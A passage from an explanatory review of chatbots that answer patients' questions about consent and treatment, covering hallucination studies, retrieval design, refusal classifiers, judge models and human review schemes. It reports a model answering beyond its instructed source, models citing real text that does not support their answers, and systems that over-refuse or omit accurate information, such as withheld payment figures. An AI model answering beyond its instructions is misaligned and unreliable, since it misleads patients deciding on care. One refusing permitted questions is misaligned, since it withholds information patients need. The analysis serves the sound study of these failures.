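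According to the results section, the three groups of 12 patients asked 20, 39 and 52 questions in total, figures that the abstract mistakenly gives as means. The actual means were 1.67 questions per patient with the physician, 3.25 with ChatGPT, and 4.33 with ChatGPT and the document. Adding the document reduced the average number of hallucinated replies per patient from 1.25 to about 0.4, even though patients asked more questions.

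The physicians also graded each hallucination as mild if it had little effect, moderate if it could confuse or unsettle the patient, and alarming if it could lead to serious harm or had nothing to do with the question.

| Grade | ChatGPT alone (39 replies) | ChatGPT with the document (52 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | 24 | 47 |
| Mild | 7 | 1 |
| Moderate | 7 | 2 |
| Alarming | 1 | 2 |

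The document greatly reduced mild and moderate errors. It showed no sign of reducing alarming ones, but three cases are too few to tell. In one mild error, ChatGPT advised a patient to sleep with a pillow between the legs, which modern surgical techniques have made unnecessary. In a moderate one, it said that one type of artificial joint may occasionally squeak, when it normally should not. In an alarming one, it described doctors taking an X-ray after putting a dislocated hip back in place, but didn't mention the X-ray they must take beforehand to rule out a fracture.

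Like the safety ratings of general chatbots, these grades do not show which errors are material. Even the alarming example is probably not material, because hardly anyone would refuse a hip replacement over the order in which doctors take X-rays.

Other features of the study make the improvement from 38% to 10% uncertain. Donner et al. assigned patients in order of enrolment rather than at random, which left the groups unbalanced. Patients in the ChatGPT-only group were about seven years younger on average than those in the other two. The physicians may also have become more practised over the three months, which could help explain why later patients asked more questions. And each version of ChatGPT answered different questions. ChatGPT alone answered six about complications, while ChatGPT with the document answered only two. Putting all 91 questions to both versions would have been a fairer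 and inexpensive test.

Much of the document's benefit may have come from making the replies shorter. ChatGPT's replies averaged 283 words without the document and 91 with it, and a longer reply has more room for a mistake. Per 1,000 words, there were about 1.4 hallucinated replies without the document and 1.1 with it. Patients still benefit from the shorter replies, especially as the physicians rated them as more complete.

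In four of the five cases where ChatGPT hallucinated while using the document, the document lacked the information needed to answer the question. ChatGPT answered anyway, despite being instructed to use only the document. The team later used these cases to improve the document, and a hospital could do the same routinely.

Before each session ended, the physicians in the room corrected the wrong answers they identified. This protected the patients, but the study therefore cannot show what patients would have believed if they had used the chatbot alone. Donner et al. also did not grade the physicians' own 20 answers in the first group, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT with the document made more errors than a physician would have.

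Patients were about equally satisfied with how informed they were in all three groups, including the one in which more than a third of ChatGPT's replies contained a hallucination. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, yet it is one of the most common measures in this literature. The abstract reports higher satisfaction with the document than without it, but the tests compared each group's satisfaction before and after the chatbot session. Satisfaction rose significantly in the group with the document but not in the group without it, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between the two groups.

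Patients in all the groups agreed that a physician's involvement is essential, with average ratings of 5.5 to 6.65 out of 7. They also had a slight to moderate preference for a physician with less accurate information over a more accurate AI tool alone, and using the chatbot did not significantly change this preference. Many patients evidently want more from the conversation than correct facts, so they might not accept a more accurate chatbot as a replacement for the physician.

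### From a wrong answer to a changed decision

To find out whether a chatbot's errors damage consent, researchers need to know what it told people and what they then believed. The table shows which of the main studies tested understanding and which counted wrong answers.

| Study | Tool | Tested understanding? | Counted wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Rumi, with hand-checked answers | Yes | No |
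| Aydin and colleagues | ChatGPT | Yes, on risks | No |
| Chung and colleagues | ChatGPT | No, clinicians gave their impression | No |
| Gan and colleagues | ChatGPT | Not reported in the review | Not reported in the review |
| Busch and colleagues | GPT-4o with documents | No, patients rated themselves | No |
| Donner et al. | GPT-4o with and without a document | Only before the session | Yes |

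None of these studies did both, as far as the published results show. Aydin's chatbot may have raised the average score while badly misleading a few patients. Donner's patients heard 20 hallucinated replies, but nobody asked them what they had understood from those replies.

The chatbots' effect on decisions is even less clear. Most of these patients already had an appointment for the procedure or had come to a clinic because they wanted it, so few were likely to change their minds whatever a chatbot told them. Xiao and colleagues did record decisions, but their study was a short survey with little at stake, and only two of the 252 people who finished the consent process declined to take part. None of the patients was deciding whether to enter a drug trial, as the man with arthritis was. *RESPECT*, the document-based assistant for research participants, is closer to his situation.

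Researchers could fill part of this gap without leaving any patient misinformed. In a study like Donner's, the physician could ask patients to explain the chatbot's answer in their own words before correcting it, and again afterwards. This would show how often patients believe a false answer and how often a correction works.

Decisions are harder to study, because it would be unethical to let someone agree to real surgery on the basis of a known error. Volunteers could decide whether they would join an imaginary trial. Half would get an accurate answer about, say, the risk of infection, and half would get a false one. The researchers would tell everyone the truth at the end. If more people agreed to join after the false answer, the difference would be a direct estimate of how many decisions the error had changed. People may choose differently when the risk is real, but even an imperfect estimate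 would be more useful for understanding consent than another satisfaction score.

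## How can a tool check its answers and decline what it should not answer?

In the hip-replacement study by Donner et al., most of ChatGPT's errors with the hospital's document came from answering questions the document did not cover. A consent tool therefore has to find the right text for each answer and identify questions it should leave to a person. Developers can screen questions before the model answers, compare several answers to the same question, or have a second model review the answer before the patient sees it.

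### One question, step by step

Suppose the man with arthritis asks his hospital's RAG chatbot, "If I quit after three months, do I have to give the money back?" The trial's information sheet says that people who withdraw early keep their visit payments. The chatbot has to find that sentence and use it to answer him.

Before anyone asks a question, the tool splits the document into passages. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this with consent forms at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. Staff use it to find out how they may reuse participants' data, but a tool for patients would follow the same steps. The researchers tried passages of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). The longest passages gave slightly better accuracy than the shortest, 81.6%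 against 79.6%, perhaps because a long passage is more likely to contain both a rule and its exceptions.

The program runs two searches for each question. One compares meanings, so "give the money back" can match "retain reimbursement" despite sharing no words. The other looks for the same words as the question, which helps with drug names and abbreviations. The Boehringer tool takes the top five passages from each search and gives the search by meaning 70% of the weight.

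The program then pastes the best passages and the question into a prompt, with instructions to answer from the passages and to say so if they don't contain the answer. In the Boehringer tool, the model must also supply the extract it relied on and its reasoning, so that a reviewer can compare them.

Finally, the program can check the reply against the source. It splits the reply into separate claims, such as "you can leave at any time" and "you keep the payments you have received", and looks for support for each one. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, cites a system that checked 13,290 claims in summaries of hospital stays. Its verdicts matched those of experts on 89% of the claims.

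This check is necessary because a model can cite a real passage that doesn't support its answer. Amugongo and colleagues instructed their model to answer "not applicable" when a form did not mention a use of data. In 48.9% of the model's errors, "not applicable" was the correct answer, but the model answered yes or no, always citing genuine text from the form.

The model also missed conditions with no standard wording. Of 108 forms that contained some further restriction on reusing data, it found the restriction in 10. A tool could mislead a patient in the same way if it missed a line on another page of the sheet saying that payments stop after two missed visits. Experts rewrote the instructions three times, which raised overall accuracy to 92.1% in the last round. But each form required 21 answers, and the model got all of them right on only 186 of the 488 forms in the validation set.

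*Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that models abstained less often when they were given retrieved passages (RAG) than when they were not, and that they often hallucinated when the passages were insufficient. Telling a model to say "I don't know" is therefore weak protection on its own.

### Screening the question first

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether a tool's documents can support an answer from whether the tool should give one. The man can't learn from any information sheet how many places will be left next month. The sheet does contain plenty of information relevant to "Should I join?", but a research team may not want a chatbot to answer that question.

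Their own method checks only whether the documents can support an answer. It converts each question into 768 numbers, keeps the combinations of those numbers that are most informative about the documents, and trains a simple classifier on examples of questions inside and outside the tool's scope. The classifier takes about 26 millionths of a second per question, while GPT-4o took about three seconds to make the same decision.

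One such classifier was right about 98% of the time on a mix of questions about COVID-19 vaccines and other subjects. The same type of classifier was right only about 60% of the time on a sample of 201 questions that hostile users had sent to a real vaccine chatbot in an organised attack.

In a further test with 150 in-scope and 150 out-of-scope questions, the chosen classifier refused only 48 of the out-of-scope questions, while GPT-4o refused 89. The classifier also wrongly refused 16 in-scope questions, and GPT-4o wrongly refused 24. A classifier is trained on examples its developers thought of, but real users also ask questions that the developers didn't anticipate. It also never sees the answer, so it can't stop a false reply to an in-scope question.

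### How RESPECT works

RESPECT, the assistant for research participants, puts a classifier of this type in front of a RAG system. Its developers at Stanford wrote 36 questions with model answers, based on the approved consent form for a low-risk study of cognitive training in people at risk of cognitive impairment. The questions cover eligibility, payment, risks and benefits, study details and results. RESPECT can search only these 36 question-and-answer pairs and has no access to the form itself.

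The developers trained the classifier on the 36 questions and on 50 other study-related questions whose answers were not in the form. If the classifier groups a new question with those 50, RESPECT replies with an apology, says it doesn't know and tells the participant to contact the study team. Otherwise, RESPECT retrieves the three most similar stored pairs, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, writes a reply from them.

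Five research staff who knew the study rated the replies to all 36 questions. Average accuracy scores ranged from 4.1 out of 5 for questions about results to 4.6 for eligibility and for risks and benefits. Completeness scores were a little lower. A reviewer noticed that RESPECT avoided giving exact payment figures even when asked, which many participants would consider a material omission.

To test refusals, the developers used LLMs to write 100 questions that RESPECT should not answer, and reviewed them by hand. They fall into four types, shown here with examples from the arthritis trial:

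- **Ambiguous:** "Does it take long?", which could refer to a visit, the knee procedure or the whole trial.
- **Misleading:** "How much is the fine for leaving early?", when there is no fine.
- **Ethically inappropriate:** "Would you join if you were me?" The developers put every question that does not ask for information in this group, especially questions about whether to take part.
- **Out of scope:** "How did the drug do in the company's other trials?", if the form doesn't say.

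This task was harder than the one the developers had trained the classifier to do, which was to recognise questions that the form could not answer. Many of the 100 test questions were ones that the tool should decline even though the form could answer them.

### The refusal–utility curve

*RESPECT* measures two things:

appropriate refusal = questions correctly refused / questions the tool should refuse

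utility = legitimate questions answered / all legitimate questions

A tool that refused everything would score 1 on appropriate refusal and 0 on utility. The classifier gives each question a probability of being in scope, and the developers choose how high that probability must be before RESPECT will answer. Raising this threshold makes RESPECT refuse more questions, both in scope and out of scope. The *refusal–utility curve* plots the two scores against each other as the threshold changes. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect system and about 0.5 for one that refuses at random, and RESPECT scored 0.81. The area is convenient for comparing designs, but a research team has to run its tool at one threshold, so the two separate scores are more useful in practice.

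The developers compared RESPECT with three other setups of the same language model. The first used three stored pairs picked at random, the second was RESPECT without its classifier, and the third had the whole consent form in its prompt instead of using retrieval.

| System | Appropriate refusal (100 questions) | Utility (36 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Random stored pairs | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| RESPECT without its classifier | 0.94 | 0.86 |
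| RESPECT | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Whole form in the prompt | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The classifier increased correct refusals only slightly, from 94 to 97 out of 100, and reduced the number of legitimate questions answered from 31 to 25 out of 36. The model given the whole form answered all 36 but wrongly answered ten of the questions it should have refused, compared with three for RESPECT with the classifier.

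The whole-form model also scored higher for accuracy. When the developers reworded the 36 questions with misspellings and slang, an automated judge scored its replies at 0.90 out of 1 for agreement with the reference answers, against 0.71 for RESPECT. In a harder test, they removed each stored question-and-answer pair in turn and asked its question. RESPECT's score fell to 0.49, while the whole-form model scored 0.94. This test favoured the whole-form model, which still had the form when RESPECT had lost the stored answer. RESPECT's refusals probably lowered its scores in both tests, so the gaps do not measure how much more often it made false statements.

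### What the trade-off means for 100 questions

Suppose participants in a study ask 100 questions, ten of which the tool should refuse. If both systems perform as they did in the test, and participants take every refused question to the study team, the results would be:

| | RESPECT | Whole form in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate questions answered, out of 90 | 62 | 90 |
| Questions sent to staff | 38 | 9 |
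| Questions answered that it should have refused | 0.3 | 1 |

RESPECT prevents 0.7 inappropriate answers and sends staff about 29 more questions, or roughly 40 for each inappropriate answer prevented. For a low-risk study of brain-training exercises, the benefit does not justify the extra questions. Some participants will not contact the team, and an unanswered question about payment or side effects can also harm consent.

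The ratio depends heavily on the share of questions the tool should refuse. If that share were half, RESPECT would send staff only about five extra questions for each inappropriate answer it prevented. When the stakes are high, as in the first human trial of a cancer drug, a team might accept 29 extra questions to stop a chatbot from telling one frightened patient that he ought to join.

The true trade-off could be better or worse than these numbers. All 36 legitimate test questions were rewordings of questions already in RESPECT's store, so a close match always existed. Real participants will also ask about things that are in the form but not in any of the 36 pairs. RESPECT will then have to refuse or work from the wrong pair, which would probably lower its utility below 0.69. The whole-form model wouldn't have this problem, but it was tested on only 36 legitimate questions, so its perfect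 score is still compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 8%.

Utility also measures whether the tool answered, regardless of accuracy, so a false reply about payments scores as high as a true one.

The scoring of refusals has a similar weakness. If a participant asks about the fine for leaving early, the best reply is that there isn't one. But the test gives credit only for declining, so a model that corrected the mistake would lose marks. A refusal could leave the participant believing in the fine. An ambiguous question often needs a follow-up question rather than a refusal. Some of the ten replies for which the whole-form model was marked wrong for not declining may have been good replies of these kinds.

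### Does a short document need retrieval?

A model can lose information through retrieval, and there may be no reason to risk this for a single consent form. *InformGen* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study of a tool that drafts consent forms, reports that most forms are 10 to 20 pages long. Current models can easily read that much at once.

Trial protocols, the technical plans that consent forms summarise, are mostly 50 to 100 pages long. In a comparison on 100 trials, consent forms drafted with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) contained only 30% of the key facts about procedures. InformGen reached 75% by first extracting the schedule of visits and a table of risks. When people corrected these tables before the model started writing, its accuracy on the facts tested rose to as much as 90%. Retrieval is hard to avoid with long documents or large collections, but it also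 misses the most information in them.

The Stanford result is weaker evidence against RAG than it looks. Most RAG tools search passages from the document itself, but RESPECT searched 36 prepared answers, so the comparison does not separate the effect of retrieval from the effect of not having the form. A fair test would give one model the whole form and another the most relevant passages from it.

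One advantage of prepared answers is that an ethics committee can read all 36 before the study opens, although the model still rewrites them for each participant. For a short form, the most promising design is probably to put the whole form in the prompt and use a separate classifier to screen for questions such as "Would you join if you were me?" The developers didn't test this design, but they note that teams could train the classifier on examples like these.

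### Asking the same question many times

A model that is guessing will often give different answers if it gets the same question repeatedly. *Semantic entropy* turns this into a number. The program collects several answers, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other. "Twelve visits" and "you'll come in twelve times" would share a group. "At least ten visits" would go in another, because it follows from "twelve visits" but does not imply it.

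*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) applied the method to questions about medical images, with 15 answers to each. Entropy ranged from zero, if all 15 answers agreed, to log₁₀ 15 (about 1.18), if all differed. The researchers tested cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.3, discarding questions with higher entropy.

Suppose the arthritis patient asks how many visits the trial involves, and a model without the schedule says ten in eight of its answers, twelve in four and eight in three. The entropy is

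−(8/15 log₁₀ 8/15 + 4/15 log₁₀ 4/15 + 3/15 log₁₀ 3/15) ≈ 0.44

so the tool would decline at a cut-off of 0.3 and answer at 0.6. As with RESPECT's classifier, somebody has to decide how many good answers to give up in order to block a bad one.

The method works because made-up details tend to vary between answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that names Toronto, Montreal and Vancouver as the capital of Canada. Kalai and colleagues used the same idea when they kept only answers that a model gave twice.

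But a model can also be consistently wrong. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, treats low entropy as a sign that an answer is factually grounded. That could be a serious mistake in a RAG tool. A model working from an outdated information sheet may answer "twelve visits" all 15 times, with zero entropy, even though the current sheet lists ten. An answer can also be consistent but inappropriate, for example if all 15 responses advised the man to join.

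*When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) notes that such methods are effective but need several runs of the model for each question, which adds considerable computation. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, report that the result also depends on which answers the model happens to produce, and that grouping is unstable when answers differ in length. Replies about consent are often several sentences long, and two replies may agree about withdrawal but disagree about payment, so a tool would do better to compare them claim by claim.

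### A second model as judge

A developer can also have another LLM read each answer and score it before release. Li and colleagues found 13 studies in health care that reported how often the scoring LLM agreed with experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

These figures look better than they are when most answers fall into one category, because a judge that approved everything would often agree with the experts. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

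κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In one reviewed study, a judge agreed with experts 80% of the time, but its kappa was 0.59, which implies that about 51% agreement would be expected by chance. Across ten studies, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. Agreement also depends on which experts the judge is compared with. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

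Li and colleagues warn that a judge from the same family as the model it checks may share that model's knowledge gaps and so miss its errors. Judges also reward fluent, confident writing and sometimes invent faults. In one study, even a recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, was sensitive to changes in the medical concepts it was asked to validate. Its agreement with human experts fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts.

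*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) shows how a patient-facing tool might use judges. A small model first sorts the question by risk. If important details are missing, the system asks the patient multiple-choice questions, for instance about pregnancy or how severe the symptoms are. GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer under instructions suited to the risk, such as not to prescribe.

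CareGuardAI uses two judges, both running on a small Llama model, to score each answer from 1 to 5, one for clinical danger and the other for hallucination. It releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini revises the answer up to three times. If the answer still fails, CareGuardAI advises the patient to see a professional. The process takes about 14 seconds on average.

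On three sets of test questions, between 98.7% and 99.8% of answers met the standard for release. However, CareGuardAI's own judges scored the answers, so these figures only show how often answers passed the system's own checks. Nasarian and colleagues separately tested the hallucination judge on 200 examples with known answers. Given one true and one hallucinated answer, it would rate the hallucinated one as riskier about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was worst at spotting plausible errors, which patients are also least likely to notice. The claim that no answer was safe but hallucinated therefore can't be accepted without further evidence.

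The first stage has better support. In a test on 466 difficult patient questions, sorting the questions and adding instructions reduced the share of unsafe answers from 19.7% to 2.8%. But the system may achieve this partly by telling patients less. In one example, a woman six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. Without the safeguards, GPT-4o-mini answered that she should ask her doctor. It added that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but usually advise against regular or high doses. Nasarian and colleagues rated this answer 4 out of 5 for danger. CareGuardAI answered only that aspirin is sometimes used, that it can carry risks, and that she should ask her doctor or midwife.

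That may be sensible for a chatbot that advises strangers, but in a consent tool it would leave out an accurate explanation, and neither of CareGuardAI's judges checks for omissions. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system can be too cautious with low-risk questions.

A third judge that looks for omissions would probably not help much yet. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three judge models, including GPT-5 Mini, could tell complete answers to patients' questions from incomplete ones. Given one of each, the judges picked out the incomplete answer between 49% and 66% of the time, depending on the model, instructions and questions. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

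When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. For example, a clinician faulted an answer about lifting weights in pregnancy for not warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge faulted it for not listing symptoms that should make a woman stop. Both criticisms are reasonable, but a program that rewrote the answer to satisfy the judge would still leave out the warning about falling weights.

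Those judges were not given a list of what a good answer should contain, and judges do better with one. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o check draft consent forms against key facts from forms written by people. Depending on the section, it agreed with human reviewers on 84% to 96% of the facts they found correctly stated, and on 79% to 95% of those they found wrong or missing. A research team could write similar lists for the questions that matter most. For example, any answer about leaving the arthritis trial would have to say that the man keeps his payments and ordinary care, but that his supply of the trial drug will stop.

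## How is human review and escalation arranged?

Automatic checks let through some false answers and block some good ones, so several hospitals and companies have people check their chatbots too. There are five main ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | Who checks | When | What the patient sees meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | A clinician reads every answer | Before the patient does | Nothing, or a note that an answer is coming |
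| Release followed by verification | A clinician or coordinator reads every answer | Minutes or hours later | The answer, ideally with a label saying that nobody has checked it |
| Live supervision | A clinician watches the conversation | As it happens | The answer, unless the clinician interrupts |
| Handoff on a trigger | The person who receives the question | After the program detects the trigger | A referral or a holding message |
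| Audit of a sample | A reviewer reads a few conversations | Days or weeks later | The answer |

For consent, a delay in review matters mainly if the patient decides before the error is corrected. If a nurse finds the false sentence about changing clinics three hours after the arthritis patient reads it, and he is due to sign next week, she has time to ring him. A patient who asks about contrast dye ten minutes before a CT scan may already be in the scanner when a reviewer finds an error in the answer. An audit at the end of the month would probably help neither of them, though it might protect later patients.

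### Approval before sending

In some clinics, a nurse already edits a model's draft before sending it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of review to whole conversations. Its system, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's AMIE that asks patients about their symptoms but withholds "individualized medical advice", meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. A second model screens each reply for such advice and can revise it up to three times. After the conversation, g-AMIE drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A doctor reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

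Actors played the patients in 60 simulated cases. In 10% of conversations, g-AMIE still gave individual advice before a doctor had approved it. The doctors sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of cases. Reviewing a case took them about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

A consent tool would need a different rule from g-AMIE's, which would let through a statement like "You'll have to change clinics if you leave" because it is neither a diagnosis nor a treatment recommendation. The consent tool's screening model would instead need a list of material subjects to hold back, such as risks, alternatives, payment and withdrawal.

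The other drawback is the wait. If the doctor is in an operating theatre all morning, the patient gets no answer until the afternoon, and may ask a general chatbot instead.

### CataractBot answers first

In *CataractBot*, Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) faced this problem at an eye hospital in Bangalore. Doctors there often saw about 50 patients and performed about ten cataract operations in a day, and couldn't be reached for hours during surgery. Staff said patients who couldn't get a quick answer often turned to friends or the internet, so the team chose to send answers immediately and have experts verify them later.

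Patients and the relatives who look after them send CataractBot questions on WhatsApp, by text or voice, in any of five languages. The program sorts each message as medical, logistical or small talk. It answers medical and logistical questions from documents that hospital staff have chosen, and marks the answers as unverified. It then sends medical questions to the patient's surgeon and logistical ones, such as those about appointments and insurance, to a patient coordinator. Each expert also receives the program's answer and is asked whether it is accurate and complete.

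The patient gets a notice that the answer is verified if the expert clicks "Yes", or a notice to wait for a correction if the expert clicks "No". The expert then types the correction, which can be rough, and the language model combines it with the original answer. To save time, the expert doesn't see the new version before it goes to the patient. In a check of 60 randomly chosen corrections, the model had incorporated all of them properly.

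After three hours without a response, the question also goes to a second expert. After six hours, both experts get a reminder, and three times a day they receive a list of all questions that have waited longer than six hours. A senior surgeon decides which corrected answers to add to the documents.

*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) covers 24 weeks of the system's use, during which 318 patients and relatives sent 1,992 messages. Five doctors and two coordinators verified 92% of the answers.

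Verification took 160 minutes on average, but times varied widely. About 52% of medical questions and 69% of logistical ones went to the second expert. Once an expert had clicked "No", the correction followed within 1.6 minutes on average. Almost all the delay came from waiting for someone to look at the question, so a hospital would speed up corrections more by having someone on duty than by improving the editing screen.

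A manual reading of the messages found only five hallucinations. In one, a patient typed "Reports?" and CataractBot replied that the surgical team already had the patient's test reports, which it had no way of knowing. But experts corrected 301 answers, most often to add missing information, and in many of those answers CataractBot had said it didn't know. Counting only hallucinations would greatly understate how often patients needed a person.

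Experts left 25% of the answers to logistical questions unverified, compared with 1.3% for medical ones. Most of the neglected logistical questions came the day before surgery, when patients and relatives repeatedly asked when to arrive. CataractBot couldn't tell them because it had no access to the schedule. The experts also had little incentive to reply, because an answer about one patient's appointment couldn't go into the shared documents and so wouldn't reduce their later work.

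In about 18 cases, an expert marked an answer as wrong but never supplied the right one, despite reminders. Those patients had been told to expect a correction but never received it. A patient still waiting for a correction might sign the consent form anyway, just because it was time for their appointment.

The doctors also contradicted one another. One verified an answer saying that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery. Another changed it to two weeks, and the senior surgeon added that version to the documents as well. CataractBot then told patients "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and doctors kept correcting it to match their own preferences. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate section of the documents. This could work for aftercare, where surgeons legitimately differ. In a trial, every participant should hear the same account of the risks,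 so the team would have to settle the disagreement rather than store both answers.

The reviews improved the tool. Experts rated 66% of the answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 85% in the last four. A research team could learn from its corrections in the same way, though it might need its ethics committee's approval before adding new wording to the documents.

Patients had already opted for surgery before they started using CataractBot, so the study doesn't show whether answers would be verified in time for consent. It also doesn't report how many people acted on an answer before it was verified. A label showing whether an answer has been verified is probably more useful than a permanent notice that AI can make mistakes, because the label changes once someone has checked the answer. Users in Ramjee's smaller pilot said this verification was the reason they trusted the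 system.

### Mo and the 15-minute limit

Alan, a French health insurer, runs a chat service where members ask doctors medical questions. In 2024 it added Mo, an LLM-based assistant that members can use while they wait. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes a much tighter version of release followed by verification. A general practitioner (GP) must rate each message within 15 minutes after Mo sends it. The GP can stop Mo at any point, and Mo can't rejoin the conversation afterwards. A GP who hides a message has to take over. At the end, the GP reads the whole exchange and writes to the patient to confirm Mo's advice or add to it.

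Mo also hands some conversations to people before giving any advice. During the three-week study, it classed 41% of 1,566 conversations as out of scope because they involved insurance, administration or signs of mental distress. Patients who were offered Mo could decline and wait for a doctor.

Mo sent 1,265 messages in the 298 conversations that patients completed with it. GPs hid three of these messages and rated another 45 as poor but left them visible. They judged that one conversation contained potentially dangerous inaccuracies. Lizée and colleagues report that the hidden messages caused no harm.

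Patients in the Mo group typically replied in about a minute, so someone could exchange around ten messages with Mo in the 15 minutes before a GP had to look at the first. If that first message was wrong, the later questions might all be based on it. The GP's compulsory final message is therefore especially valuable for consent, because a person has read the full conversation before the patient leaves it.

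Alan could set such a short limit because its GPs were already on shift to answer members' chats. The surgeons in Bangalore were operating.

### A doctor watching every chat

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, used live supervision when they first tried AMIE with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent appointments at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit. Each patient shared their screen on a video call, and a doctor whom they couldn't see watched the whole conversation. Seven doctors took turns as supervisors. They had to stop the chat if they saw any of the following:

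- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress related to the chat
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to end the session

No supervisor had to stop a chat, but with 100 patients, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The four criteria for stopping a chat addressed safety rather than accuracy, so none would clearly have applied if AMIE had misstated the cost of a test.

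Supervisors left smaller errors to the debrief. As soon as the chat ended, they spoke to the patient on the same call to answer concerns and correct anything AMIE had got wrong. Brodeur and colleagues report three remarks by supervisors during or at the end of the chats. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that the date of a patient's past operation was still in the future. TechTarget gives a higher total from the version in The Lancet, so the two versions seem to have counted differently.

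A debrief suits consent well because the supervisor rarely needs to interrupt the chat to correct a false statement about payment or withdrawal, as long as they correct it before the person decides. But the supervisor must watch the whole chat, so this takes at least as much staff time as having the conversation in person. A debrief makes most sense for a tool's first few dozen users. Brodeur and colleagues began with ten patients, then paused recruitment and read all the transcripts before continuing.

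A later check in the study worked less well. The patient's clinician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 patients who attended, and in 16 of these they said they had not had a chance to review either document. It is not known whether clinicians read them for the other 38 patients. When a trainee doctor saw the patient, the transcript went to the trainee and not to the senior doctor overseeing the visit. A hospital that relies on clinicians to read transcripts should set aside time for this and record whether they do it.

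Screening patients in advance missed some who needed help from a person. The study excluded pregnant patients and those seeking help with their mental health, but one patient from each group still began a chat because the recorded reason for their visit differed from what they wanted to discuss. A trial's chatbot could face the same problem if a participant mentions a pregnancy that isn't in their records.

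### Handoffs and samples in hospital chatbots

Hospitals that offer a chatbot to all their patients can't have a doctor watch every conversation. PatientGPT, which Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut launched with the company K Health, relies mostly on triggers and samples of conversations. *Hospitals roll out chatbots* (Palmer, 2026) reports that when patients describe their own symptoms, the tool switches to questions based on fixed clinical flowcharts, then directs them to an emergency room, urgent care, a video appointment or their usual doctor. If a patient needs urgent or emergency care, the tool stops answering questions.

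For less urgent matters, the patient has to complete the handoff. Hartford HealthCare and K Health (2026) say that patients can book a visit or paste a summary of the chat into a message to their doctor. Someone who is unsure about a line in a consent form might not bother, or might not realise they need to if the chatbot has given them a confident answer.

Hartford reduced human review as the number of users grew. Clinicians monitored every conversation in the pilot. *Is Patient-Facing AI a Trusted Source of Information for Patients?* (Cheney, 2026) reports that Hartford analysed 200 interactions for quality and safety. K Health's founder told Palmer that a March pilot of 400 conversations had revealed no apparent safety problems. PatientGPT had failed in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios in an earlier test designed to provoke failures. After the wider launch in April, clinicians were to read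 about 20 randomly chosen conversations a day, while a separate AI agent reviewed every conversation. HealthTech's *Moving Toward a More Seamless Patient Experience With AI* (2026) adds that this agent checks whether PatientGPT has sent patients to the right place and refers conversations to a clinician if necessary. Hartford planned to invite more than a million adults to use PatientGPT by the end of 2026.

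A random sample of 20 conversations a day can help estimate an error rate but gives each patient little protection. Suppose the tool has 1,000 conversations a day and 1% of them contain a material error. Ten patients a day would be misled, and the sample would include one of their conversations about once every five days. Over a month, clinicians would read 600 conversations and see about six with errors, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. About 98% of the misled patients would depend on the AI reviewer or on noticing the error themselves. Laurah Turner, an AI specialist at the University of Cincinnati, asked Palmer what happens when something goes wrong in an unreviewed conversation, and whether patients can report it.

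Less is publicly known about Emmie, the chatbot in the medical-records company Epic's patient portal. Emmie can suggest that a patient book a visit. An Epic director told Newsweek that the company runs thousands of variations of automated tests and monitors Emmie's output daily. Such tests can show that an update has made the answers worse in general, but they don't notify a particular patient who has already received a wrong answer. Neither Newsweek nor Palmer describes clinicians routinely reading Emmie's answers.

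Some systems apply the trigger before the main model writes anything. Healink, a tool for questions after a hospital or clinic visit, has a separate module to intercept those about life-threatening problems. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it on past questions, so their results don't show how quickly a person would respond to a live one.

### Five roles for a chatbot in research consent

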